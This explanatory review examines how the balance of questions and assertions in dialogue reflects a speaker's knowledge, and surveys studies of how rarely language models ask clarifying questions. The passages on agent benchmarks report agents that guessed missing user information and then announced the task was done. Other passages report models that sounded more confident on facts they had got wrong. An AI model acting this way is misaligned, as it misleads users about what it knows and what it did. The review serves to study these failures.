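# The Ratio of Questions to Assertions as a Signal of Epistemic State in Dialogue

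## What could the balance of questions and assertions reveal?

The ratio of questions to assertions compares how often a speaker asks for information with how often that speaker states something as true. It can also be expressed as a question share, which is the number of information-seeking questions divided by the total number of questions and assertions. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have long treated asking and stating as clues to a speaker's epistemic state, meaning what the speaker knows, believes and is unsure of. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also ask and state things, and the mix can change within one conversation. For example, a model may begin with questions and later make only statements.

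In an invented example, a tenant asks a model for a letter telling the landlord to "sort out" the boiler. The model asks whether "sort out" means a repair or a new boiler, and when the boiler failed. The tenant answers that they want a repair and that it failed on Monday. The model asks nothing after that. It drafts the letter and states how many days the landlord has to respond. A few messages later, the tenant mentions that their sister has moved in and pays half the rent. The model replies that the tenant should sign alone because they are the only person on the lease.

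The model may have stopped asking questions because it had enough information. On this reading, two answers had filled the gaps in the request, the tenant had written "my lease" from the start, and another question would have wasted time. Or the model may have stopped checking even though the sister's arrival raised a doubt about who is on the lease. The transcript shows two questions followed by a run of statements in either case. Using the shift as a warning sign therefore requires knowing how often it occurs in each case. If models stop asking questions just as often after getting the information they need as after losing track of the user, the shift doesn't help distinguish between the two.

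### Common ground and the work of building it

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, meaning that both speakers hold them and take each other to hold them. The tenant knows whose names are on the lease, and the model may guess them correctly, but because of the second condition, the names are not common ground until each side can take the other to have them right.

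Clark and Brennan use "grounding" for the work speakers do to establish that they understand each other. In AI, the word often refers to factual support, which means tying an answer to documents or facts. A letter can have either one without the other. It might cite housing law accurately but demand a new boiler that the tenant never wanted, or capture the tenant's wishes exactly but invent the legal deadline.

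People never understand each other perfectly, so they aim for a mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. For example, Clark and Schaefer (1989) note in *Contributing to Discourse* that callers and operators in telephone directory enquiries set a higher standard than people in casual conversation, because a name or number has to be exact.

In Clark and Schaefer's model, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One speaker presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yeah, and only then does she answer no. Although he had uttered the question, he did not succeed in asking it until she understood him. Her reply was a clarifying question,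 which tries to settle what the other speaker meant or needs, and it showed exactly which part of his utterance she had not understood.

Questions like hers are evidence of trouble, but Clark and Schaefer argue that people also look for positive evidence of understanding. They rank five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, starting the relevant next contribution, acknowledgement ("uh huh"), demonstrating understanding (for instance, by paraphrasing), and repeating the words verbatim. Most of these involve no question. When the model drafts a sensible repair letter, the draft is evidence that it understood the request, so a run of assertions can mean that conversational grounding is working well.

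The evidence is provisional, though. In one of Clark and Schaefer's transcripts, a speaker asks who evaluates a property and is told that the surveyor does. The speaker meant to ask who decides the asking price, and has to say so ("no, I meant...") before the conversation can continue. The first answer looked like acceptance of the question but rested on a misunderstanding. Grounding by assertion works only if the partner notices such errors and objects, and a tenant who skims a long reply may miss the clause about the lease.

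Clark and Schaefer criticised theories of discourse in which whatever a speaker says enters the common ground automatically, or does so unless somebody complains. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) made a similar criticism of language models, finding that their text appears to presume common ground where people would work to build it. It also argued that the model initially bears the burden of checking, because the user knows things about the task that the model does not and often gives an underspecified request, one that lacks information needed to fulfil it as intended.

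Shaikh and colleagues separate clarifying questions from follow-up questions, in which the speaker takes the last message as understood and asks for more information. They cite a test from Benotti and Blackburn, in which a question is probably clarifying if it sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it. The model's question about "sort out" was clarifying. Its question about when the boiler failed was a follow-up, so it was already a sign of understanding. A drop in follow-up questions is much weaker evidence of lost common ground than a drop in clarifying questions, even though both lower the question share by the same amount.

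### Why asking and asserting might show what a speaker knows

In his classic paper *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle classifies the acts people perform in speaking, such as stating, asking and promising, partly by the state of mind each one expresses, which he calls its sincerity condition. Someone who states something expresses a belief in it, even if they are lying and don't hold that belief. Speakers can assert the same thing with different degrees of commitment, as in "I guess Bill stole the money" and "I solemnly swear that Bill stole the money." The words "I guess" are a hedge, which is wording that lowers the commitment behind an assertion.

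Searle classes questions with requests and orders because asking one is an attempt to get the hearer to say something. A question therefore expresses a want, which is a weaker clue to what the speaker knows than it may seem. Speakers can want an answer for reasons other than ignorance, and people who don't know something may not care enough to ask.

Timothy Williamson proposed a stricter rule, that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the case for this rule, much of which comes from ordinary conversation. People may challenge an assertion with "How do you know?", and the speaker cannot dismiss the question by replying that they never claimed to know. A speaker who answers "I think so" or "probably" has retreated to a weaker claim. Many people also find it improper to state flatly, before the draw, that a lottery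 ticket will lose, even though the odds are overwhelming. Under Williamson's rule, this is improper because nobody yet knows that the ticket will lose.

Critics think that requiring speakers to know what they assert is too strict. Some require only that the assertion be true, others that the speaker have good reason to believe it. Jennifer Lackey's version lets speakers assert what the evidence supports even if they don't believe it. Others want the standard to vary with the setting. The choice of standard affects whether a listener may conclude that the speaker knows the assertion is true or only that the speaker has grounds for it. But all these standards describe what speakers ought to do, so an assertion is informative about a particular speaker to the extent that the speaker follows the rule.

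It is not obvious that language models treat an assertion as expressing a belief. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle philosophers call Moore's paradox. Like people, the models mostly judged these sentences less acceptable than coherent ones but more acceptable than flat contradictions. When the speaker in the story was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so not asserting it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off.

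Zheng and colleagues then asked each model separately what a speaker with given beliefs and evidence could say, and what beliefs and evidence a speaker must have to have said a given sentence. When choosing what a character could say, the models went by the character's beliefs, even against the character's evidence. When judging who could have said the paradoxical sentence, they accepted characters who, by the models' own earlier answers, would not have said it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The experiment concerns fictional speakers, so it leaves open whether a model's own statements follow its own information. But it is a reason not to infer a model's beliefs from its assertions as we do with people, and philosophers still dispute whether a model can assert at all. We can safely use "assertion"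 for a statement that a model puts forward as true, with or without a hedge, and "epistemic state" for the information and uncertainty that researchers can show its outputs or internal activity to carry.

### When wording and knowledge come apart

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in fine detail, distinguish epistemic status from epistemic stance. *Epistemic Status* (Heritage, 2026) defines a person's status as how much that person knows about a matter relative to the others present. Its companion entry, *Epistemic Stance* (Heritage, 2026), defines stance as the knowledge or ignorance that a speaker's wording displays. Speakers display knowledge by asserting and ignorance by asking.

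People usually take care to match their claims to what they know. In one of Heritage's examples, a bystander reports a traffic accident to an emergency line. Within a few seconds, the caller says that the people involved are not injured, then that they don't look injured, and then that they say they're fine. Each revision brings the claim closer to what the caller is in a position to know. If models hedged like this caller, we could infer their uncertainty from their words.

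In some familiar exceptions, the questioner already knows the answer, as when an examiner asks "What's the time?" Heritage notes that this exchange can look exactly like a sincere one until the third turn, when a sincere questioner says "Oh thank you" and an examiner says "That's right. Well done!" Lawyers in court also rarely ask a question without knowing the answer. Bluffers are the opposite exception, because they claim authority on matters they know nothing about.

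Status can also change what an utterance does. "You know where he is then" works as a question, despite its grammar, when said to a person who plainly does know. Heritage (2013), in *Action formation and its epistemic (and other) backgrounds*, calls linguistic form a fairly reliable guide to the action, but one that the speakers' relative status can override. If the model had written "So you're the only one on the lease", the tenant could have heard a request for confirmation. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI and treats status as a matter of rights as well as access. On this account, disagreement starts when a speaker is certain about something that the other person regards as theirs to know. What a user wants is among the clearest examples of such knowledge.

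There is some direct evidence that models can sound surer than they should. *AssertBench* (2025), which tested how models respond when a user presents a factual statement as true or as false, found that most models asserted themselves more on facts they had misjudged in neutral wording than on facts they had judged correctly. The pattern was statistically significant for several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the reverse. These models are now old. A model can also be confident in a wrong first judgment, so the result is clearer evidence that assertiveness fails to track accuracy than that it fails to track uncertainty.

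### Uncertainty about the user, about the facts, and in the wording

A model talking with the tenant could be unsure what the tenant means, for example whether "sort out" covers a replacement. A clarifying question helps with that. The model could also be unsure what is true, for example how many days the law gives the landlord. Asking the tenant is then mostly useless, and the model would do better to look up the rule.

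Standard theory divides uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, and aleatoric, which comes from unclear data and cannot be reduced. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division fails in conversation. A vague request looks aleatoric because more training would not reveal what the user wants, but one question can settle it. The two kinds are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which standard estimates of each had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates were measuring nearly the same thing. Those experiments used tasks with fixed outputs, such as image classification, and the argument about conversation does not depend on them.

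Their remedy is to treat "underspecification" uncertainty as a separate category. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes information the user hasn't provided from gaps in the model's knowledge. It repeats a warning from earlier work that AI agents tend to be systematically overconfident, which weakens any method that relies on their uncertainty to decide when to ask.

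The doubt conveyed by the wording is also a separate matter. The model might have been unsure about the lease and the legal deadline and still have stated both flatly, or it might have added "perhaps" to claims it had right. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates genuine markers of uncertainty from performed ones, and found the performed kind about twice as dense in model-written text (0.114 on its scale) as in text by human experts (0.057) or non-experts (0.058). The presence or absence of a hedge in a model's reply may therefore be partly a habit of style.

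### Terms for measuring confidence and internal activity

Because wording is an unreliable guide, researchers also compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, and look at the computation behind its replies.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. The confidence may be a figure the model states when asked, known as verbalized confidence, or a probability computed from its outputs. Calibration describes a large set of answers, so a single answer can't be well or poorly calibrated.

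AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. If a detector scores requests by how ambiguous they are, its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous request scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving every score leaves it unchanged, so a detector can rank requests very well and still be badly calibrated.

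As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the ambiguity of a request, from hidden states. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and turns the sum of the results into a prediction. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information that predicts the property. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have detected something correlated with ambiguity, such as the length of the request.

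Steering is a way to test whether a model uses a particular direction, meaning a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. Researchers add some multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model runs and see whether behaviour changes, for instance whether the model asks more clarifying questions. If the rate of questions changes, activity along that direction can influence asking. However, a large enough multiple can also produce hidden states that never arise in ordinary use, so the result does not by itself establish that the direction normally affects whether the model asks the tenant about the lease.

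## How are questions and assertions counted, and what can the count hide?

If q is the number of information-seeking questions and a is the number of assertions, the ratio is q/a and the question share is q/(q + a). When a model opens with two questions and no assertions, the share is 1 but the ratio is undefined, even though this is the kind of reply where the model is checking most. The share also stays between 0 and 1, whereas the ratio has no upper limit. One reply with nine questions and one assertion has a ratio of 9, enough to dominate an average over dozens of replies with ratios near zero. The share is undefined only for replies with neither questions nor assertions, such as "You're welcome!", and researchers can leave those out.

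Averaging the share of questions across replies can still mislead. Suppose a model's first reply is a single question and its second is 19 assertions. The shares are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Pooling the replies gives one question in 20 sentences, or 0.05. The results differ because averaging weights replies equally and pooling weights sentences equally, so a published share is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which method they used.

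### Choosing what to count

Researchers can count the replies that contain a question or the sentences that are questions. The choice matters a lot for chatbots because their replies are long. If a model writes 12 sentences about tenancy law and then asks whose name is on the lease, the reply contains a question, but only one of its 13 sentences is a question. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) gave each message a single label, choosing the most relevant one if several applied. If a model had asked in one message what "sort out" meant and when the boiler failed, only one of those questions would have counted.

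The international standard for labelling dialogue, ISO's *Language resource management* (2020), divides talk into functional segments instead of turns, because turns can be long and complex. A functional segment is the shortest stretch of talk that does something in the conversation. If a clerk says "let me see" halfway through giving a train time, the answer is one segment with a gap in it, and "let me see" is a separate segment that gives the clerk time to think.

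Labelling each segment of a dialogue by its communicative function is accurate but laborious. In *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions defined by the ISO 24617-2* (2020), Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos knew of only one public collection with full annotations, which held 15 English and 9 Dutch dialogues with fewer than 3,000 segments in all.

Whichever unit researchers choose, they also have to decide whose assertion each sentence is. Software that splits text into sentences will find a dozen statements in the letter the model drafts for the tenant. But a statement like "I have had no hot water since Monday" is the tenant's claim to the landlord. Counting drafts as the model's own assertions would lower the question share of any conversation that moves from planning to writing.

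### Form is a poor guide to function

ISO classifies an utterance by how it changes what the hearer believes, wants or expects. A hearer who takes "Do you know what time it is?" as a question learns that the speaker doesn't know the time, but a hearer who takes it as a reproach for being late learns that the speaker does know.

*Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2* (Bunt, 2017) advises annotators to "think functionally, not formally", so "Would you like some coffee?" is most likely an offer, and "Shall we go?" a suggestion. An utterance counts as a question only if the speaker wants some information, assumes that the hearer has it, and puts pressure on the hearer to provide it. A speaker informs by making known something they assume to be correct.

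These definitions suggest computing the question share by counting information-seeking acts in q and information-providing acts, including answers and corrections, in a. Offers, promises, instructions and greetings count in neither. Bunt treats "Tell me what time it is please" as a request rather than a question, but it belongs in q because it seeks information.

The table applies this to some invented sentences from the boiler conversation.

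| What the model writes | Form | What it does | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean a repair or a new boiler?" | Question | Clarifies the request | q |
| "So you want a repair." | Statement | Asks for confirmation | q |
| "Tell me when it failed." | Command | Asks for information | q |
| "Shall I also write to the council?" | Question | Makes an offer | Neither |
| "Who wants a cold flat in January?" | Question | Makes a point | a |
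| "I understand." | Statement | Acknowledges | Neither |

Searching for question marks finds three questions here, and so does labelling sentences by function, but only one sentence is found by both methods. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that a quick search finds the right sentences. Shaikh and colleagues used such a search as a rough check on training data, and it was good enough to show how rarely the assistant's answers contained a question.

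Counting question marks misses questions phrased as statements, which are common. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, cite studies of recorded conversation in which statements were the most frequent form of clarification request. The count also includes rhetorical questions, which don't seek information. In the essays analysed in *Saying More Than They Know*, human authors used rhetorical questions at more than twice the rate of language models, so counting question marks would make the humans look more inquisitive than they were. The gap may differ in chat.

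Even a sincere question may not be meant to get information. Shaikh and colleagues read 160 places where a human giving emotional support had clarified, followed up or acknowledged and a simulated supporter had not. Of these failures, 27% were missing follow-ups that sought more information, and 13% were missing follow-ups meant to keep the conversation going. Similarly, a chatbot that ends every reply with "What else is on your mind?" could have a healthy share of questions without ever checking what the user meant.

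Identifying hedged assertions also takes more than a word search. ISO's scheme lets annotators mark an assertion as uncertain, so a hedged claim still counts as an assertion. In Bunt's examples, "Peter, Alice, and Bert will probably come" is marked as uncertain, but "I'll probably come around eight o'clock" is not, because "probably" applies to the time and not to the speaker's commitment to come.

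### Separating clarifications from follow-ups

Studies of language models use much shorter lists of acts than ISO does. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) used three: clarification, follow-up and acknowledgement. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) added several more, including repair (directly correcting a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), reformulation (putting the same request in different words) and overresponse (replying with more than the user reasonably asked for). Repairs and reformulations are especially useful because they signal that a misunderstanding has already happened, which a count of questions can't do.

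These labels don't correspond exactly to q and a. In the 2025 scheme, clarification includes clearing up a possible misunderstanding without asking anything, and the example of a follow-up is a user's "Can you make it longer?", which is a request. In 2023, acknowledgement covered only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, but in 2025 it also included repeating part of a request before carrying it out. Rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

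The "OK" test for telling clarifications from follow-ups dates back to Malte Gabsdil's work in 2003. In one of Benotti and Blackburn's examples, Lara says there are only two people in the class, and Matthew replies "Two people?" He could hardly say "OK, two people?", because "OK" would accept what he is querying, so his question is a clarification. In another, a sergeant reports an accident and the lieutenant asks "Who is hurt?" "OK, who is hurt?" sounds fine, so the lieutenant has understood the report and is following up.

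The test fails when a speaker uses "OK" to accept only part of a message. Someone who has just received directions can naturally say, "Ok. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" even though they are checking what the directions meant. The "Ok" might mean only "I heard you". Benotti and Blackburn therefore replace it with evidence that the hearer has already done what the other person wanted. "Ok, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" sounds odd, so the revised test correctly classifies the question as a clarification.

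However, the repaired test also widens the category. "OK, I've written the letter. When did the boiler fail?" is odd too, so the boiler question, which the simple test treats as a follow-up, becomes a clarification. Benotti and Blackburn accept this, and they count questions such as "Do I take the stairs up or down?" as clarifications, although earlier researchers had treated them as ordinary questions. In their recordings of pairs working through a virtual-world game, leaving out questions about how to carry out an instruction would have cut the number of clarifications by more than half.

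### How far to trust the labels

Cohen's kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. If two people agree on 86% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.72. Shaikh and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.72 for two annotators in 2023 and an average of 0.71 for three in 2025. In both studies the annotators had first discussed their disagreements, so people working separately would probably agree less. Much of the early disagreement in the 2025 study was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, the distinction that matters most for detecting lost common ground.

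Benotti and Blackburn reached 0.84 with their repaired test, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 in two older studies. But they used different recordings and watched video of the game as they labelled, so the test may not explain the whole difference.

People could label only part of the data, so both Shaikh studies had a language model label the rest. Such classifiers are usually scored by F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (R, the share of real cases that are flagged). It equals 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. With instructions alone, GPT-4 scored 0.40 on clarifications and 0.70 on follow-ups, often confusing the two. After Shaikh and colleagues added labelled examples to the prompt, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.91.

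The smaller GPT-4o-mini, which Shaikh and colleagues used in 2025, scored 0.67 on clarifications even with examples. The test set contained only seven clarifications, so each one accounted for 14 percentage points of recall. Today's models may well do better than either, but researchers would still be scoring them against human labels that are unreliable on this distinction.

Classification errors matter more when the act being counted is rare. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of real clarifications and wrongly flags 1% of all other turns. If the true rate halves from 2% of turns to 1%, the measured rate falls by less than a third, from 2.6% to 1.8%.

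### Longer answers lower the share

Even when every question and assertion is labeled correctly, the question share can fall just because replies get longer. A reply with one clarifying question and four assertions has a question share of 0.20. If a later reply has one clarifying question and 19 assertions, its share is 0.05. The share has fallen by three quarters, although the model asked one question each time. A model whose answers grow over a conversation will show this decline even if it asks a question in every reply.

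Reporting questions per turn and assertions per turn alongside the share shows which of them changed. Per-turn counts are not enough by themselves because they treat a question asked before any answer the same as one asked after 19 assertions, when the model may already have acted on a guess.

### What one conversation can show

Chatbots request clarification so rarely that the count in a short transcript depends mostly on chance. Suppose a model requests clarification in 2% of its turns, about the rate that Shaikh and colleagues found for chatbots, and that turns are independent. The probability that ten turns contain no requests is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. At a rate of 1%, it would be 90%. Seeing no requests in ten turns therefore favours the 1% rate over the 2% rate by a factor of only 1.1.

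Detecting that halving takes a lot of data. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, the standard formula for the number of turns in each group gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

Even this estimate is too low, because turns in the same conversation are not independent. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Shaikh and colleagues found that the chance of a user correcting or rephrasing something rose from 12% to 30% if the user had also done so in their previous turn. If clarifications cluster as well, with a correlation of 0.1 between turns in the same conversation, comparing two sets of ten-turn conversations requires 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many turns, or about 4,400 in each group.

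Researchers need hundreds of conversations to support a claim that a model has started asking fewer questions. They also have to compare early and late turns in which the requests leave out similar amounts of information. Otherwise, the drop may only mean that people make their vaguest requests first.

A single conversation is better evidence about particular moments than about a rate. The boiler transcript shows that the sister's arrival raised a doubt about the lease, that the model didn't ask about it, and whether the tenant later had to correct the letter. A run of turns without questions is informative by itself only where asking is normal. If a model usually asked for clarification in 30% of turns on similar requests, ten turns without a clarification would happen by chance less than 3% of the time. That would be a good reason to reread the transcript, although the model might still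 have had all the information it needed.

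## How often do language models ask, and what sets the rate?

Most language models rarely ask clarifying questions. In tests of ordinary chat, they do so for a few percent of requests, even when something important is missing. But the rate is easy to change. One model asked for clarification on about 2% of very vague requests as released and 91% after extra training.

The studies of these rates counted different units (messages, turns, first replies or whole tasks), and none measured a question share, so their figures can't be compared to show a trend.

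### GPT-3.5 in place of a human expert

In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues tested how GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, would continue existing conversations between people. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. Before each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave the model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. The model and the person therefore always responded to the same history. However, the model's replies never affected what came next, so the experiment measured how often it asked at a given point, not how its own conversations would have developed.

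In emotional support, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8% of the model's. Acknowledgements made up 12.9% of the human messages and 1.1% of the model's. People asked clarifying questions in about 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

Across the three collections, Shaikh and colleagues reported that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. Recalculating the average from their rates for each collection gives about 73%. The difference also varied a lot. In the English lessons, the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers (11.6% of messages against 12.0%), so the shortage of follow-ups came from the other two collections.

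GPT-3.5 also asked follow-up questions at different points in the support conversations than the original supporters did, with a kappa of 0.12 for their agreement. Shaikh and colleagues had pairs of people with counselling jobs write the next message in the same conversations, and the pairs agreed moderately on when to ask a follow-up (a kappa of 0.36).

An early comparison of models that are now obsolete suggests that training affects the rate of follow-up questions more than ability does. GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI had trained with an older procedure, asked follow-ups in 29.4% of its support messages, about as often as people did. The more capable GPT-4 asked them in only 12.3%.

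### Real users and real chatbots

The 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues used logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, so the models were responding to real users. The models clarified in 2% of their turns and the users in 6%. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models. The 2% is approximate because the software used to label the turns was unreliable at labelling clarifications.

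Shaikh and colleagues summarise this by saying that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify. But that compares assistants with users, who have different jobs in the conversation, and a user faced with a long answer has plenty to ask about. The study also includes a fairer comparison, with people doing the assistant's job. In MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of turns. The difference was in follow-ups, of which MultiWOZ users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

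Whether a rate of 2% is too low depends on how often the assistant misunderstands. Chatbot users corrected the model or rephrased their request in about 23% of their turns, while users talking to human assistants did so in about 7%. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in the tasks, since Shaikh and colleagues warn that the collections are hard to compare directly. Still, the human assistants seem to have needed fewer questions to avoid the same amount of misunderstanding. They also gave more than the user had asked for in only 5% of turns, compared with 45% for the models.

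Corrections and rephrasings tend to cluster. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was a correction or rephrasing rose from 0.12 to 0.30 when the user's previous turn was also one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. This doesn't show that an early failure to ask causes the later ones, because a hard request or a user who rephrases a lot would produce the same pattern even if the model's questions made no difference. Good turns also cluster. In WildChat, the chance of a turn that builds on shared understanding rose from 0.32 to 0.47 after another such turn.

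### Testing whether models ask when they should

Rates from logs don't show which requests needed a question, so Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They first trained a forecaster, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a request alone what the user would do after the reply. The user might build on the answer, clear up some confusion, correct the model, or do none of these.

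The forecaster's AUROC averaged 0.61. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51, barely better than chance. These results suggest that an opening request carries only a little information about whether the user will later have to correct the model, though a better forecaster might score higher. RIFTS includes only requests that the forecaster classified correctly and with high confidence, so its labels are more reliable than the forecaster's predictions overall.

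A model scores a point if it asks a follow-up question where the user went on to build on the answer, asks a clarifying question where the user had to correct or clarify something, or does neither on the remaining requests. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on about 2% of the others. About 24% of the requests needed no question, so a program that never asked one would have scored slightly higher than the average model.

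The scoring is harsh in places. One request that supposedly calls for clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", which a model can answer usefully by listing the common causes. Shaikh and colleagues also raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54% by using a forecaster to decide when to tell the model to ask. A similar forecaster had selected the test requests, so part of this large gain may reflect agreement between the two forecasters.

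### Vague requests in 2026

Newer models still rarely ask in ordinary chat. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant and removed information step by step, so they knew exactly what was missing from each version. One original request was to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The "intent-vague" version asks the model to "work on" the article but keeps the format and focus. The "fully vague" version is just "Help me work on this article".

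They tested seven models on 250 requests in each version and recorded whether the first reply asked a question or gave an answer.

| Model | Asked when intent-vague | Asked when fully vague |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% |

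Two graduate students judged 100 of the vague requests. Each thought a question was warranted for at least 96% of the intent-vague requests and all of the fully vague ones. These judgments may make the models look worse than they are, because the students saw the complete request next to the vague one and knew what was missing. Someone who saw only the intent-vague version might well have guessed that the user wanted a summary, especially since these versions keep 77% of the original information on average.

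I would put more weight on the fully vague requests, which make up about 19% of the total. A request like "Help me work on this article" is hard to answer well without asking a question, yet no model asked one in response to more than 11% of such requests.

### Agents that can consult a user

Rates are much higher in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 services such as Gmail and Slack. In 100 of its tasks, the agent needs information that only the user has. In one, the agent has to email a woman's husband to rearrange a family dinner, but her preferred time isn't recorded in any of her apps. A second model plays the user and answers direct questions, but doesn't volunteer the missing information.

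Between August and September 2026, Yang and colleagues ran 12 models on these tasks, each in five different harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). Agents consulted the user in 47.7% of attempts with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the lowest rate, and 96.2% with GPT 6 Astra, the highest.

The agents and chatbots were tested under different conditions, so the results don't show that agents are simply better at asking. The agents were instructed to ask the user for any information missing from the apps instead of guessing, and the annotators had designed every task to need something from the user. The agents could also ask at any point in a long attempt, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first reply.

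Consultation also covers more than asking questions. An attempt counts if the simulated user sent any reply other than a signal ending the conversation, even if the agent had announced that it was finished and the user was correcting it. Yang and colleagues checked 30 first messages from each of two models in attempts with a reply, and found that 22 from Claude Fable 5 and 24 from Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for the missing information. Some of the other messages reported that the task was done after the agent had guessed a value.

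Asking once may not be enough, either. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about a scheduling conflict and accepted the first alternative without finding out how long the meeting needed to be. In another harness, it asked again, learned that the meeting needed two hours, and found a date that worked.

The user never replied in 29.5% of attempts. Of these, 4.7% succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts with a reply. Most of the successes without a reply came from a default choice that happened to match the hidden answer. On a task about choosing a playlist, all 45 such successes picked the same title, and all 45 would have failed if the annotator had chosen the other plausible playlist as the answer. These agents acted as though they knew what the user wanted, but nothing they had found in the apps established it.

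### Training on preferred answers

Developers usually adapt a language model for chat in two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has chosen one answer over the other. Two common methods for preference training are DPO and PPO.

In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning does not improve grounding and that preference training erodes it. They had each model write the supporters' messages in the emotional-support conversations. The percentages of messages containing each act are as follows.

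| Model and training | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction tuning | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 7B, instruction tuning | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama 7B, then PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |

Follow-ups fell in all three comparisons. Given the margins of error, Mistral's drop could be chance, but the consistent direction makes a real effect likely. Clarifications rose slightly in two comparisons and fell slightly in one. Mistral's acknowledgements increased by more than half.

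Shaikh and colleagues report that follow-ups, acknowledgements and clarifications became 7.0% less common on average after PPO. That average obscures a 15% rise in clarifications, because follow-ups fell by 20% and acknowledgements by 16%.

The stronger evidence for "erodes" is in the timing of the acts. As Mistral's DPO training went on, its agreement with the human supporters about when to use each act declined, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. So preference training seems to have made these models ask fewer follow-ups and match human timing less closely on all three acts, but it did not clearly make them clarify less.

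Follow-ups may have fallen because the preferred answers in the training data contained fewer questions. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues think this happens because people or models compare single replies. A direct answer looks useful immediately, but a question helps only after the user answers it. A model trained on such comparisons can learn to ask less without learning anything new about what users want.

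### Training on questions that pay off

Training can also push the rate up. Zhang and colleagues' method, DialogGRPO, rewards a model for questions that bring out missing information. They start with an incomplete request and give a second model the missing details, so that it can propose several questions worth asking. A simulated user answers each one. The reward for a question is

R = α × min(n, n_max) + Q

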